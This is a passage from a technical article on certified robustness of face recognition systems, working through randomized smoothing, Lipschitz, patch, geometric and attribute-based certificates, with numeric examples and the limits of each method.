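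The certificate also depends on a correct upper limit on $L$. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Flaws in the certifying program can also invalidate the certificate. Tobler et al., cited by Brau and colleagues, showed that a flawed program by Leino and colleagues certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so its constant depends on the rounding in the whole pipeline.

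### Certificates from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing works with any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard certificate for it in 2019.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel value, and the classifier answers A on a share $p$ of noisy copies of $x$. We want to know how far A's share can fall if someone first changes the image by $\delta$, of length $r$. For any noisy image, let $t$ be its distance from $x$ measured in the direction of $\delta$. That image is more or less likely after the change than before by the factor

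$$\exp\left(\frac{2rt - r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on $t$ and grows with it. The classifier that loses the most votes is therefore one that answers A on all images with $t$ below some cut-off $c$, and on no others. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Since A's share around $x$ is $p$, we have $\Phi(c/\sigma) = p$, or $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the change, A's share is

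$$\Phi\left(\frac{c - r}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least this share. It is above one half, and A still wins the vote, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The worst-case classifier in this proof has a flat boundary, as the four-pixel rule does. Noise moves that rule's score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{20}$, so $p = \Phi\big(1.4/(\sigma\sqrt{20})\big)$ for the probe. Thus $p$ is 89.5% when $\sigma = 0.25$ and 73.4% when $\sigma = 0.5$. The radius is 0.313 in both cases, which is again the exact value.

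Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. As a function of the image, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any classifier. Averaging over noise therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal matrices do in LipNeXt.

### Sampling error and running cost

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the program has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. If all $n$ copies get the answer A, the calculation for an error-free test applies. With 300 copies we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 99%, which for $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of

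$$0.5 \times 2.326 = 1.16.$$

With 3,000 copies, $p$ is at least 99.9% and the radius is 1.55. If the classifier gives three of the 3,000 another name, the radius drops to 1.40. Doubling the radius of 1.55 would take more than nine billion copies, all given the same name.

At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 could be false. Reducing that rate to one in a thousand raises the number of copies from 300 to about 690. The program also has to take the vote whenever it identifies someone, since the guarantee covers the vote and not the underlying network. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network and has no sampling error.

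The proof holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier still works on very noisy images. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Face networks trained without noise would probably fail at this level, since black and white specks alone caused many errors in the tests by Kang and colleagues. Engineers can train a network on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of an ordinary network. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, can serve as the denoiser, and the classifier needs no retraining. The certificate remains valid because the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one program. But if the denoiser turns noisy photographs of B into clean faces that look like A, nearly all the votes can go to the wrong person.

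### Limits on the change to each pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a Euclidean radius. As with eigenfaces, this allows only a tiny change per value when all the values change at once. A 112 by 112 colour photograph has 37,632 values, so if they all change by the same amount, the most each can change is the radius divided by $\sqrt{37{,}632}$, which is about 194. The radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of 0.006 per value, or about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

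A better calculation from the same votes can't improve this, because the classifier might have a flat boundary that weighs every value equally. A slightly larger change of this kind would then alter the answer. Certifying a larger change at the same $p$ requires more noise. For a change of 0.1 per value with $p = 99\%$, $\sigma$ would have to be 8.3, more than eight times the range from black to white, and the face would be invisible.

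The problem extends beyond this example. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) cites three papers that found a "curse of dimensionality" in randomized smoothing. Larger photographs make the problem worse, although they usually make recognition easier.

### How far away a pair of glasses is

The table gives the Euclidean length of some changes to a 112 by 112 colour photograph, with brightness from 0 to 1.

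| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Every value moves by one brightness step | 0.76 |
| **Certified radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$** | **1.16** |
| One pixel changes from black to white | 1.73 |
| A 10 by 10 pixel sticker changes each value under it by 0.5 | 8.7 |
| A face of average brightness 0.5, evenly lit, dims by a tenth | 9.7 |
| Another person's photograph, different by 0.15 at every value | 29.1 |
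| Dark glasses change a tenth of the values by 0.5 | 30.7 |

Adding the glasses moves the image about 26 times the certified radius from the original. Even changing a single pixel from black to white moves it outside the certified ball. The classifier may well handle all these changes correctly, but the certificate does not cover them.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 30.7 would require $1 - p$ to be about $10^{-819}$, and no sample could be large enough to establish that. With $p = 99\%$, it would require a $\sigma$ of 13. Better networks will not bring certified radii up to 30.7 either. If the classifier correctly identifies the people in both the original photograph and the other person's photograph in the table, the certified balls around the two photographs can't overlap, so they can't both have a radius above half the distance between the photographs, which is 14.6.

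Norm-ball certificates do suit the threat of an attacker who alters an image file by amounts too small to see. Such changes are about the size these certificates cover, and the guarantee holds even for the worst of them.

### Certificates when strangers may appear

A system that has to reject strangers usually compares embeddings by angle. It has no fixed list of scores, so the formula with $\sqrt{2}$ does not apply directly. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved that an embedding network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is still enough for a certificate. They describe this as the first such result for open-set face recognition.

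A short geometric argument shows how such a certificate can work. Engineers call the length $n$ of the probe's unscaled embedding $e(x)$ the feature norm. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, a change to the image of length $r$ moves the embedding by at most $r$. This can turn its direction by at most $\arcsin(r/n)$, as long as $r$ is less than $n$. Suppose the embedding makes an angle $\varphi$ with A's gallery embedding, and the program accepts angles up to $\tau$. It will continue to accept the probe as A for every change shorter than

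$$n \sin(\tau - \varphi),$$

provided that $\tau - \varphi$ is at most 90 degrees. For a rejected stranger, the same formula with $\varphi - \tau$ certifies the rejection.

With a feature norm of 5, an angle of 40 degrees and a threshold of 70 degrees, the radius is 2.5. If the feature norm is 0.5, the radius is 0.25, although the similarity score is the same. Paik and colleagues likewise found that the certified radius is proportional to the feature norm.

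When Paik and colleagues applied an existing training method to typical face recognition systems, the certified radii were very small. This is likely because face networks usually learn from angles alone, so training does not reward long embeddings. The researchers proposed a different training method that gives larger radii and tested it on a proof-of-concept implementation. The test is evidence that the method works in principle, but much weaker evidence that it could match the accuracy of an ordinary face recognition system.

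The choice between A and B again depends on the sign of $e(x)^{T}(g_A - g_B)$. If $\Delta$ is the probe's cosine similarity to A minus its cosine similarity to B, the same reasoning gives a radius of

$$\frac{n\,\Delta}{\lVert g_A - g_B \rVert}.$$

Eigenfaces are a special case because projecting onto them never makes a change to the image larger. In the four-pixel example, the embedding is a single number, the weight 0.313. A and B lie in opposite directions, so $\Delta$ and $\lVert g_A - g_B\rVert$ both equal 2, and the radius equals the feature norm, 0.313.

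Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, proved a similar certificate for programs that judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. They scale embeddings to length one, which removes the factor $n$. If the probe is at 40 degrees from A and 80 degrees from B, with A and B at right angles to each other, the certified radius is 0.42. The general formula with $\sqrt{2}$ would give 0.30, and keeping a feature norm of 5 would give 2.1. Stretching a short embedding to length one would magnify changes, so their program abstains when the feature norm is below 1, which never happened on their test collection.

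### Smoothing an embedding

Smoothing can also work on embeddings. Since a list of 512 numbers can't vote, Wu and colleagues average the embeddings of many noisy copies and compare the average with the gallery. Let $D$ be the distance to the nearest gallery embedding of anyone else, minus the distance to the nearest one of the right person, and let $K$ be the greatest length an embedding can have. They prove that the nearest neighbour still shows the right person for changes shorter than

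$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{8K}\right).$$

For embeddings of length one and $\sigma = 0.5$, a $D$ of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.16. $D$ can't exceed 2, so the radius is at most 0.67. Sampling also adds computation. By the paper's error bound, it takes about 11,600 noisy copies to estimate the average of 512-number embeddings to within 0.05 of its true value with 99% confidence. The paper's tests used general image retrieval benchmarks.

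A system with a fixed gallery could instead let each noisy copy vote for a final answer, such as "A" or "unknown". Kumar and Goldstein (2021) note in *Center Smoothing* that the bound behind Cohen's certificate holds for any yes-or-no function of the image. The radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ again, or 1.16 in the example, and the certificate also applies to strangers.

Kumar and Goldstein designed a method for outputs that are neither names nor embeddings, such as the box that a detector draws around a face before recognition begins. Their program runs the detector on noisy copies and picks the box with the smallest median distance to all the others. The distance between two boxes is one minus the share of their combined area that they have in common. The program then finds the distance $R$ from the chosen box that includes a large enough share of the noisy results. For $\sigma = 0.5$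 and changes of up to 0.5, that share is about 87%, with a small allowance for sampling. With 99% confidence, no such change can move the chosen box by more than $3R$. If $R$ is 0.1, the old and new boxes still share at least 70% of their combined area. The factor of 3 makes the guarantee loose, but a few extreme results among the noisy copies cannot spoil it, as they could if the method used an average.

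The closest later work is on speaker recognition, which identifies people by their speech. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted smoothing to this task and tested it with several models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two collections of recorded speech. They present it as the first use of such certificates for speaker recognition. As in face recognition, the program compares an embedding with those of enrolled people, but the certificate also covers only small additions to the signal.

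Researchers have also applied the noise to attributes of the face instead of its pixels, but *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) reports "remarkably low" certified accuracy for changes small enough to preserve identity.

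## Certificates for shadows, occlusion and accessories

The dark glasses in the previous section moved a photograph 26 times as far as the certified radius, and any norm ball large enough to include them would also include other people's faces. To certify a face in glasses, we need a perturbation set that contains the glasses but leaves out most other images at the same distance. The usual way to build one is to describe the change with a function $T(x; c)$. It takes a photograph $x$ and a short list of settings $c$, such as the depth of a shadow or the position of a sticker, and returns the altered photograph. A certificate then proves that

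$$f(T(x; c)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $C$ is the set of allowed settings.

The four-pixel rule returns A when $7x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 - 5x_4 > 1.8$. For the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$, the left side is 4.8, which leaves a margin of 3. If every pixel can change independently, the certificate only covers changes of less than $3/16$, or about 0.19, per pixel. If only contrast and brightness can change, each value $v$ becomes $\alpha v + \beta$. The coefficients add up to 4, so the margin becomes $4.8\alpha + 4\beta - 1.8$. For $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and $\beta$ between $-0.2$ and 0.2, the margin is always at least 1.24, so the answer is guaranteed to stay A even though the first pixel can fall by 0.34.

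### Glasses, masks and grids that cause errors

Shadows and accessories also matter for security, because an attacker can choose them. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that people wearing glasses with specially printed frames could evade a face recognition network. Sometimes the network identified the wearer as a specific other person the researchers had chosen. In 2022 Alon Zolfi and colleagues evaded recognition with a printed cloth face mask. The system they tested identified about 3% of the people who wore it, compared with at least 83% for the other masks they tried. That same year, Yiqi Zhong and colleagues found that a well-placed shadow could make classifiers misread road signs, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in digital tests.

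A competition in 2025 compared altered images of several kinds. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe its final test, which used 11,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people. The entrants did not know in advance which alterations the organisers would use. The table shows how often, in percent, an alteration stopped the two best entries from matching two photographs of the same person:

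| Alteration | Winner | Second-placed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of black lines over the face | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Corruption of the leading digits of pixel values | 81.8 | 99.95 |
| Noise designed to fool face networks, in small patches | 40.6 | 27.6 |
| Designed noise of another type | 14.0 | 20.8 |

The grid did far more damage than the designed noise, even though it didn't need to be tailored to a particular network. Part of the difference is probably due to the winning program blurring each image slightly before recognising it, which removes fine noise but leaves a grid of lines mostly intact. Grids were also hard to detect. One program for spotting altered images scored 0.989 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.773 on grids.

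Tremoço and colleagues conclude that preventing a match is easier than impersonating someone. This holds for three of the four entries they compare. The fourth shows the opposite, but its results are weak evidence because it had an error rate of 39% on unaltered photographs. All the alterations were digital, so the test included no worn accessories or real shadows.

### Brightness, contrast and rotation

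A digital photograph has a limited number of brighter and darker versions, because each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Pei, Cao and colleagues used this limit in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) to build VeriVis, a program that generates every distinct version of an image and runs the classifier on all of them. Adding a constant to all the pixels gives at most 511 versions. Rotating a 224 by 224 image by up to two degrees either way gives at most 95,496, if the program moves each pixel to the nearest position on the grid.

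The result is an exact proof for the listed images, and it requires no knowledge of the network, so Pei and colleagues could apply VeriVis to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They also tested a network called MobileNet with four simple changes to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. MobileNet's answer never changed for 28.5% of the photographs when VeriVis replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, 34.6% with the darkest value and 31.0% with the brightest. It never changed for 32.8% when VeriVis used mirror images, including upside-down ones. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%.

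VeriVis also slid a covering over the image, but the covering was one fixed picture, so it only had to check each position once. If the pattern can vary, a greyscale patch of 30 by 30 pixels has $256^{900}$, or about $10^{2167}$, possibilities. Pei and colleagues note that varied lighting with shadows also produces a much larger search space, and that a program may only be able to check such spaces probabilistically.

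Two years later, Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented DeepG in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG covers every setting in a continuous range without listing images. It is hard to describe the altered images accurately enough for a verifier. Suppose the brightness of the four-pixel probe changes by up to 0.2, and the classifier is again $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$. If the verifier gives each pixel a separate range, its lower bound is $1.4 - 8 \times 0.2 = -0.2$ and the proof fails. But all four pixels change by the same amount, so the true score stays at 1.4.

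DeepG avoids this loss by bounding each pixel with two linear functions of the settings, one below its value and one above. For a brightness change $\beta$, pixel $i$ is exactly $x_i + \beta$. When the verifier substitutes this into the score, $\beta$ appears with the coefficient $3 + 1 - 1 - 3 = 0$ and cancels. In a rotation, a pixel's value is a curved function of the angle, so DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

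1. It calculates the pixel's value at a few random angles and fits a line that lies below these values but as close to them as possible.
2. The line may still be too high between the sampled angles. DeepG divides the range of angles into pieces and bounds the error on each, using the error in the middle and a limit on how fast it can change. It keeps dividing the pieces with the largest bounds until the overall bound is accurate enough.
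3. It lowers the whole line by this bound.

For one pixel of a handwritten digit, the line computed from five angles between 0 and 45 degrees was $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle in radians. Its error was at most 0.10, so lowering it by that amount gives $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, which lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the range. The same procedure gives the upper line.

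Balunović and colleagues compared this with separate pixel ranges on 100 images from each collection. The percentages in the table refer to the images that the network classified correctly before any change:

| Images and allowed changes | Certified with separate ranges | Certified with DeepG | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 7.1 | 87.8 | 0.0 |
| Digits, shifts up to 2 pixels | 0.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 |
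| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4 | 87.8 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 1°, size and contrast up to 1%, brightness up to 0.001 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 3.8 |

Only 1.4% of cases remained undecided for CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees. The network classified 71.2% of unaltered images correctly, so the certified accuracy over all images was about 63%. The last row is less impressive because a brightness change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file.

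*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) presents a faster successor, Super-DeepG, which replaces the slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. It handles classification, and a broader set of transformations remains future work. Rotating a flat image and changing its brightness uniformly do not reproduce the effects of a head turning to the side or a nose casting a shadow.

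Another method applies random noise to the settings instead of the pixels. Linyi Li and colleagues introduced it in 2021 under the name TSS. Adding a brightness of 0.1 and then 0.05 is the same as adding 0.15, so the smoothing theorem works for brightness as it did for pixels, and the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 99\%$, the classifier withstands any uniform change of up to 0.23. For a 112 by 112 colour photograph this is a Euclidean change of 45, or 39 times the radius of 1.16 that pixel noise gave. (The program must keep values that are brighter than white or darker than black, because cutting them off would break the addition rule.)

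Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. TSS therefore samples many angles, bounds how much the image can change between them, and adds enough pixel noise to cover the angles in between. It reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

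### How two masks defeat one patch

If a covering has a known position but an unknown pattern, every covered pixel can take any value from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. Verifiers for deep networks can handle such a simple perturbation set directly. In 2023 Xingwu Guo and colleagues added layers to the network that place the covering, so a single proof could include all positions. They also proved that this verification problem is NP-complete.

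Patch certificates avoid analysing the network at all. In 2022 Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal presented PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image from an ordinary classifier and compares its answers. It needs a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The program then works as follows:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
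2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place and add each of the masks in turn as a second one.
3. If all the answers in step 2 agree with that mask's original answer, return it. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the photograph without a patch under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. If it is, the program returns the right name for any patch that the masks can cover.

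To prove this, let $m$ be a mask that covers the patch. The patched photograph looks exactly like the clean one once $m$ is applied to both, so the answer with $m$ is correct. If all the answers in the first step agree, they are therefore all correct. If another mask gives a wrong answer that differs from the majority, that answer fails the test in the second step, because adding $m$ hides the patch and the condition then guarantees the correct answer. If the correct answer is outside the majority, mask $m$ passes the test, because the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask is. If the correct answer is the majority, no wrong answer passes, so the program returns the majority answer.

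We can try this on four pixels, with each mask replacing one pixel with mid-grey, 0.5. The coefficients of $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$ add up to zero, so subtracting 0.5 from every pixel doesn't change the score. Measured this way, the probe's four pixels contribute 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and a mask sets its pixel's contribution to zero. The worst pair of masks hides the two outer pixels and leaves a score of 0.2, so the answer is A under every pair and the condition holds.

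Suppose a black sticker covers the first pixel, which makes its contribution $-1.5$. The original rule scores the image at $-0.7$ and returns B. Three of the four masks also give B, but hiding the first pixel gives a score of 0.8 and the answer A. Keeping that mask and adding each of the four in turn gives scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. All are positive, so the program returns A. Unlike the original rule, the two-mask program therefore has a certificate against any one-pixel covering of this probe.

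The guarantee depends on the size, shape and number of patches. If a patch can cover two neighbouring pixels, one mask must hide the left half of the image and another the right half. Together they hide the whole image, so the condition fails. With two separate stickers, one black on the first pixel and one white on the fourth, no single mask covers both. All four masked images are classified as B, and the program outputs B. Shape also matters, because a mask that hides a square of 10 by 10 pixels cannot hide a strip of 100 by 1, even though both contain 100 pixels.

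PatchCleanser's accuracy was 83.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch placed anywhere and covering 2% of the image. Even for a patch this small, the classifier must tolerate large masked areas. The patch is 32 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. If the program uses 36 masks in a six by six arrangement, each must be 64 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 16% of the image.

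Checking every pair is also slow. *CertMask* (2025) chooses masks that cover every possible patch with a controlled amount of overlap, and the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It reports higher accuracy than earlier methods, with and without patches. The method still requires a known patch size, and *CertMask* leaves unknown sizes to future work.

A certificate of this kind applies to a clean photograph with a known label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to images of several objects, defines the guarantee as a lower bound on performance, whatever the patch contains and whichever of a stated set of regions it covers. It uses the certification procedure only for evaluation. A camera at a door, however, may receive an image that already contains a patch, with no label or clean copy available. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem by certifying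 images after deployment.

In certified detection, a system shown an image with a patch must either name the object correctly or raise an alarm. Earlier methods could not certify a photograph if the classifier got it wrong or gave different answers under different masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to both cases. An alarm may be enough at a door with a guard, but many people wear glasses or scarves for ordinary reasons, and frequent false alarms would make the system hard to use.

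### Whether glasses and masks fit within the certified sizes

On a 112 by 112 photograph of a face, a 2% patch is a square about 16 pixels wide, which is enough for a small sticker. Suppose sunglasses fill a strip 80 pixels wide and 25 high, or 16% of the image. The smallest square that contains the strip is 80 pixels wide, and two masks of that size in opposite corners would hide 84% of the photograph.

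Masks in the shape of the glasses would hide less, at most 32% for two masks together. But if the glasses could be anywhere, there would be 2,904 possible positions and over four million pairs of masks to check. Covering all those positions with fewer masks would require larger ones.

The position of glasses is predictable because face recognition programs usually align the eyes before they compare faces, so the glasses always cover the same strip. The program could black out that strip in every photograph and classify the rest, which immediately proves that no pattern on the glasses can affect the result. The same works for face masks if the program uses only the area around the eyes. Pararajasingham mentions eigenface methods of this type, with a reported accuracy of 87.5% on the small Yale face database. Protecting against either covering with the two-mask argument is much harder, because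 the classifier would have to recognise people with both areas hidden, which leaves little more than the forehead.

All of these proofs assume that the uncovered pixels exactly match the clean photograph. But a real hat casts a shadow on the face, and sunglasses may make the program align the eyes slightly differently. Tests on the AR Face Database, which Pararajasingham also cites, show that even methods designed for coverings remain sensitive to the particular combination of accessory and lighting.

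### Changes learned from photographs

Nobody has a short formula for how a face looks as a lamp moves around it. In 2020 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter suggested learning one from pairs of photographs that show the same scene before and after a change. Their network summarises the change as a short list of numbers, $z$, and learns to reconstruct the second photograph from the first one and $z$. If $G(x, z)$ is the reconstruction, the perturbation set is

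$$\{\, G(x, z) : \lVert z \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

For their lighting experiments, they used about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting arrangements. The task was to identify the material at every pixel. They trained models to withstand the learned lighting changes and certified them by adding random noise to $z$.

If $G$ reproduces a real photograph only approximately, we can allow for the error by adding a norm ball around every generated image. Suppose a network has learned that shadows subtract up to $(0.28, 0.24, 0, 0)$ from the four-pixel probe. The darkest version scores 0.32 under the original rule. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 8, so the answer is also A for every real photograph that differs from a generated one by less than $0.32/8 = 0.04$ at each pixel.

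This allowance is probably too small for deep networks. If a generator is wrong by 0.02, about five brightness steps, at every value of a 112 by 112 colour photograph, most people would hardly notice the difference. But the Euclidean error is 3.9, more than three times the certified radius of 1.16.

GenProve, which Matthew Mirman and colleagues presented in 2021, verifies a generator and a classifier together. It considers all the images the generator produces as $z$ moves along a straight line from one list to another. In a ReLU network the line bends only where a unit switches on or off, so the output is a chain of straight segments. A weighted sum is lowest at one of a segment's two ends, so each segment is easy to check. But a deep network can create an enormous number of segments, so GenProve encloses some groups of them in boxes to save time. It can also calculate bounds on the share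 of the line for which a property holds.

A line describes only one gradual change. In 2023, Harleen Hanspal and Alessio Lomuscio verified broader sets of $z$. They attached an invertible network to the classifier to avoid passing each set through a full image generator during verification. Their approach can express changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion if the generative model has learned them.

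*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses words to describe changes to an image, and applies to models that connect images with text. A prompt such as "round" defines a direction, and the method calculates how far an image can move in that direction before the model's answer changes. It also allows for some deviation from the direction. The experiments covered colour, style, texture and background on part of ImageNet. There is no standard way to measure whether a change matches its description, so the evaluation relies partly on people looking at examples.

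### Smoothing over the attributes of a face

No certificate published by October 2026 appears to cover real shadows or worn accessories on faces. The closest is a study of computer-generated faces by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. They used StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Earlier researchers had found directions in this 512-dimensional space that change one attribute at a time, at least approximately. The study used five, and allowed each attribute $i$ to change by an amount $\delta_i$ up to a limit $\varepsilon_i$:

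| Attribute | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The researchers chose these limits by looking at many generated faces and judging when the person still seemed to be the same. They combined the limits into one condition:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\varepsilon_i}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

If the glasses change by their full limit, the other four attributes can't change at all. If all five change by the same fraction of their limits, each can reach only 45% of its limit.

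The tests covered three face networks, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace photographs and the other on VGGFace2. The gallery held one image of each of 100,000 generated people. For 5,000 of them, a program searched for a change within the limits that would make the network match the face to someone else. ArcFace still recognised 84.9% of the faces, the CASIA-WebFace network 76.9% and the VGGFace2 network 71.0%.

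Relative to the limits, the successful changes altered eyeglasses the most and smile and gender the least for all three networks. This fits the results of Sharif and colleagues, although the generator adds ordinary-looking glasses rather than specially printed ones. Larger galleries also made the networks easier to fool. As the gallery grew from 5,000 people to a million, accuracy under attack fell from around 85% to around 70%.

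These results show that the networks can fail, but not where they are safe. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, an earlier version of the paper, the results varied with the search. ArcFace's accuracy was 99.2% after the shortest search and 83.0% after the longest. A second search method looked for the smallest change that would fool each network. It succeeded for all 5,000 people, but only 3 of the changes it found for ArcFace were within the limits, compared with about 750 for the first method.

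To obtain guarantees, Pérez and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the five attributes. They generated many versions of each face with random changes and averaged the network's scores over them. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise in attribute $i$, the averaged answer stays the same whenever

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

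where $p_A$ is the average score of the winning person and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. They certified 500 people, with 10,000 noisy versions of each face to estimate the scores, and accepted a 0.1% chance of error per certificate.

The paper gives no percentage for the "remarkably low" certified accuracy within the allowed region, but it reports the average size of the certified regions, expressed as the radius of a ball with the same volume. With the noise scaled to the five limits, the average was 0.56 for ArcFace, 0.49 for the CASIA-WebFace network and 0.44 for the VGGFace2 network. The allowed region has a radius of 0.46 by the same measure, so the averages are close to it in size. The certified share was therefore probably not close to zero, and the sizes must have varied widely from face to face.

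Failing to certify a face doesn't prove that an attack on it exists. The low certified accuracy therefore doesn't demonstrate that stronger attacks could fool these networks, although Pérez and colleagues conclude that it does. The smoothing itself may have lowered the certified accuracy. Suppose the noise in each attribute has a standard deviation equal to that attribute's limit, which was one of the settings they tested. To certify the whole region, the correct person's average score must then be at least 84%, if the runner-up gets all the rest. But with five attributes changing at once, about 96% of the noisy faces lie outside the allowed region, where the generated face may no longer look like the same person. Halving the noise would bring 45% of the faces inside, but would raise the required score to 98%.

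The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. StyleGAN sometimes produces visible flaws, its training photographs probably represent some groups better than others, and changing one attribute can affect another. In the earlier version, they also found that many of the unconvincing examples involved children's faces. None of the five attributes represents a shadow, a scarf or a face mask.

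The certificate also starts from the 512 numbers that generated the face. A photograph was not generated from such numbers, so a program would first have to search for a set that reproduces it, and the guarantee would then apply to the reproduction.

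## From a certificate to a working system

In a face recognition system at a door, a camera takes a picture, one program finds the face, another straightens and shrinks it, a network computes an embedding, and the system compares that embedding with the gallery. Almost every certificate so far starts from the shrunken image, and researchers usually compute certificates for photographs they chose and labelled beforehand.

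### Certified accuracy and the next photograph

Suppose a classifier is tested on 500 images. With a certificate at a radius of 1, it names 310 correctly and 10 wrongly. The other 180 have no certificate. Its certified accuracy is 310 out of 500, or 62%. Allowing for sampling error, its certified accuracy on all images from the same source is probably between 58% and 66%.

The program has to try to certify each photograph as it arrives, because the 62% certified accuracy doesn't determine whether a particular photograph has a certificate. It could open the door only if certification succeeds, and otherwise call a guard. In this example, it would answer 64% of the time and be right in 310 of those 320 cases, or 97%. The 97% matters more to whoever runs the door, but certified accuracy doesn't measure it. A classifier with 310 correct certified answers and 100 wrong ones would also have a certified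 accuracy of 62%, but only 76% of its certified answers would be right.

Certifying on arrival adds a delay, which is negligible for eigenfaces. If a network needs two milliseconds per image, randomized smoothing with 3,000 noisy copies takes six seconds. The verification competition allowed up to 100 seconds per task on some image benchmarks, which is too long to keep someone waiting at a door.

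The system certifies a ball around the photograph it receives, which someone may already have altered. If the alteration is smaller than the certified radius, the original photograph is inside the ball and would have received the same answer. If it is larger, the certificate does not cover the original. Suppose an attacker changes the four-pixel probe by a distance of 0.7, which moves its weight from 0.313 to $-0.387$. The program answers B and correctly certifies that answer to a radius of 0.387, but the original photograph of A is 0.7 away, outside the ball.

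### From the camera to the aligned face

Shrinking a picture before classifying it usually extends the guarantee to larger changes in the original. If the program averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a change to the large picture produces a change at most a quarter as long in the small one. A certified radius of 1.16 for the small picture is then a radius of 4.64 for the large one, as long as the program crops and aligns the face in the same way.

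But a slight change to the picture can also move the crop. If shifting a 112 by 112 colour photograph by one pixel typically changes each of its values by about 0.03, the Euclidean change is 5.8, five times the radius of 1.16. Kumar and Goldstein's smoothing method limits how far the detector's box can move, but not tightly enough. In the earlier example, it guaranteed that the old and new boxes share at least 70% of their combined area, which still allows a box 112 pixels wide to slide sideways by about 20 pixels.

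Saving the picture alters it too. Rounding every value to one of 256 brightness levels can move a 112 by 112 colour photograph by up to 0.38, a third of the same radius. If compression typically changes a value by two brightness steps, the distance is 1.5, which exceeds the radius, so a certificate for the uncompressed photograph would no longer cover the compressed one.

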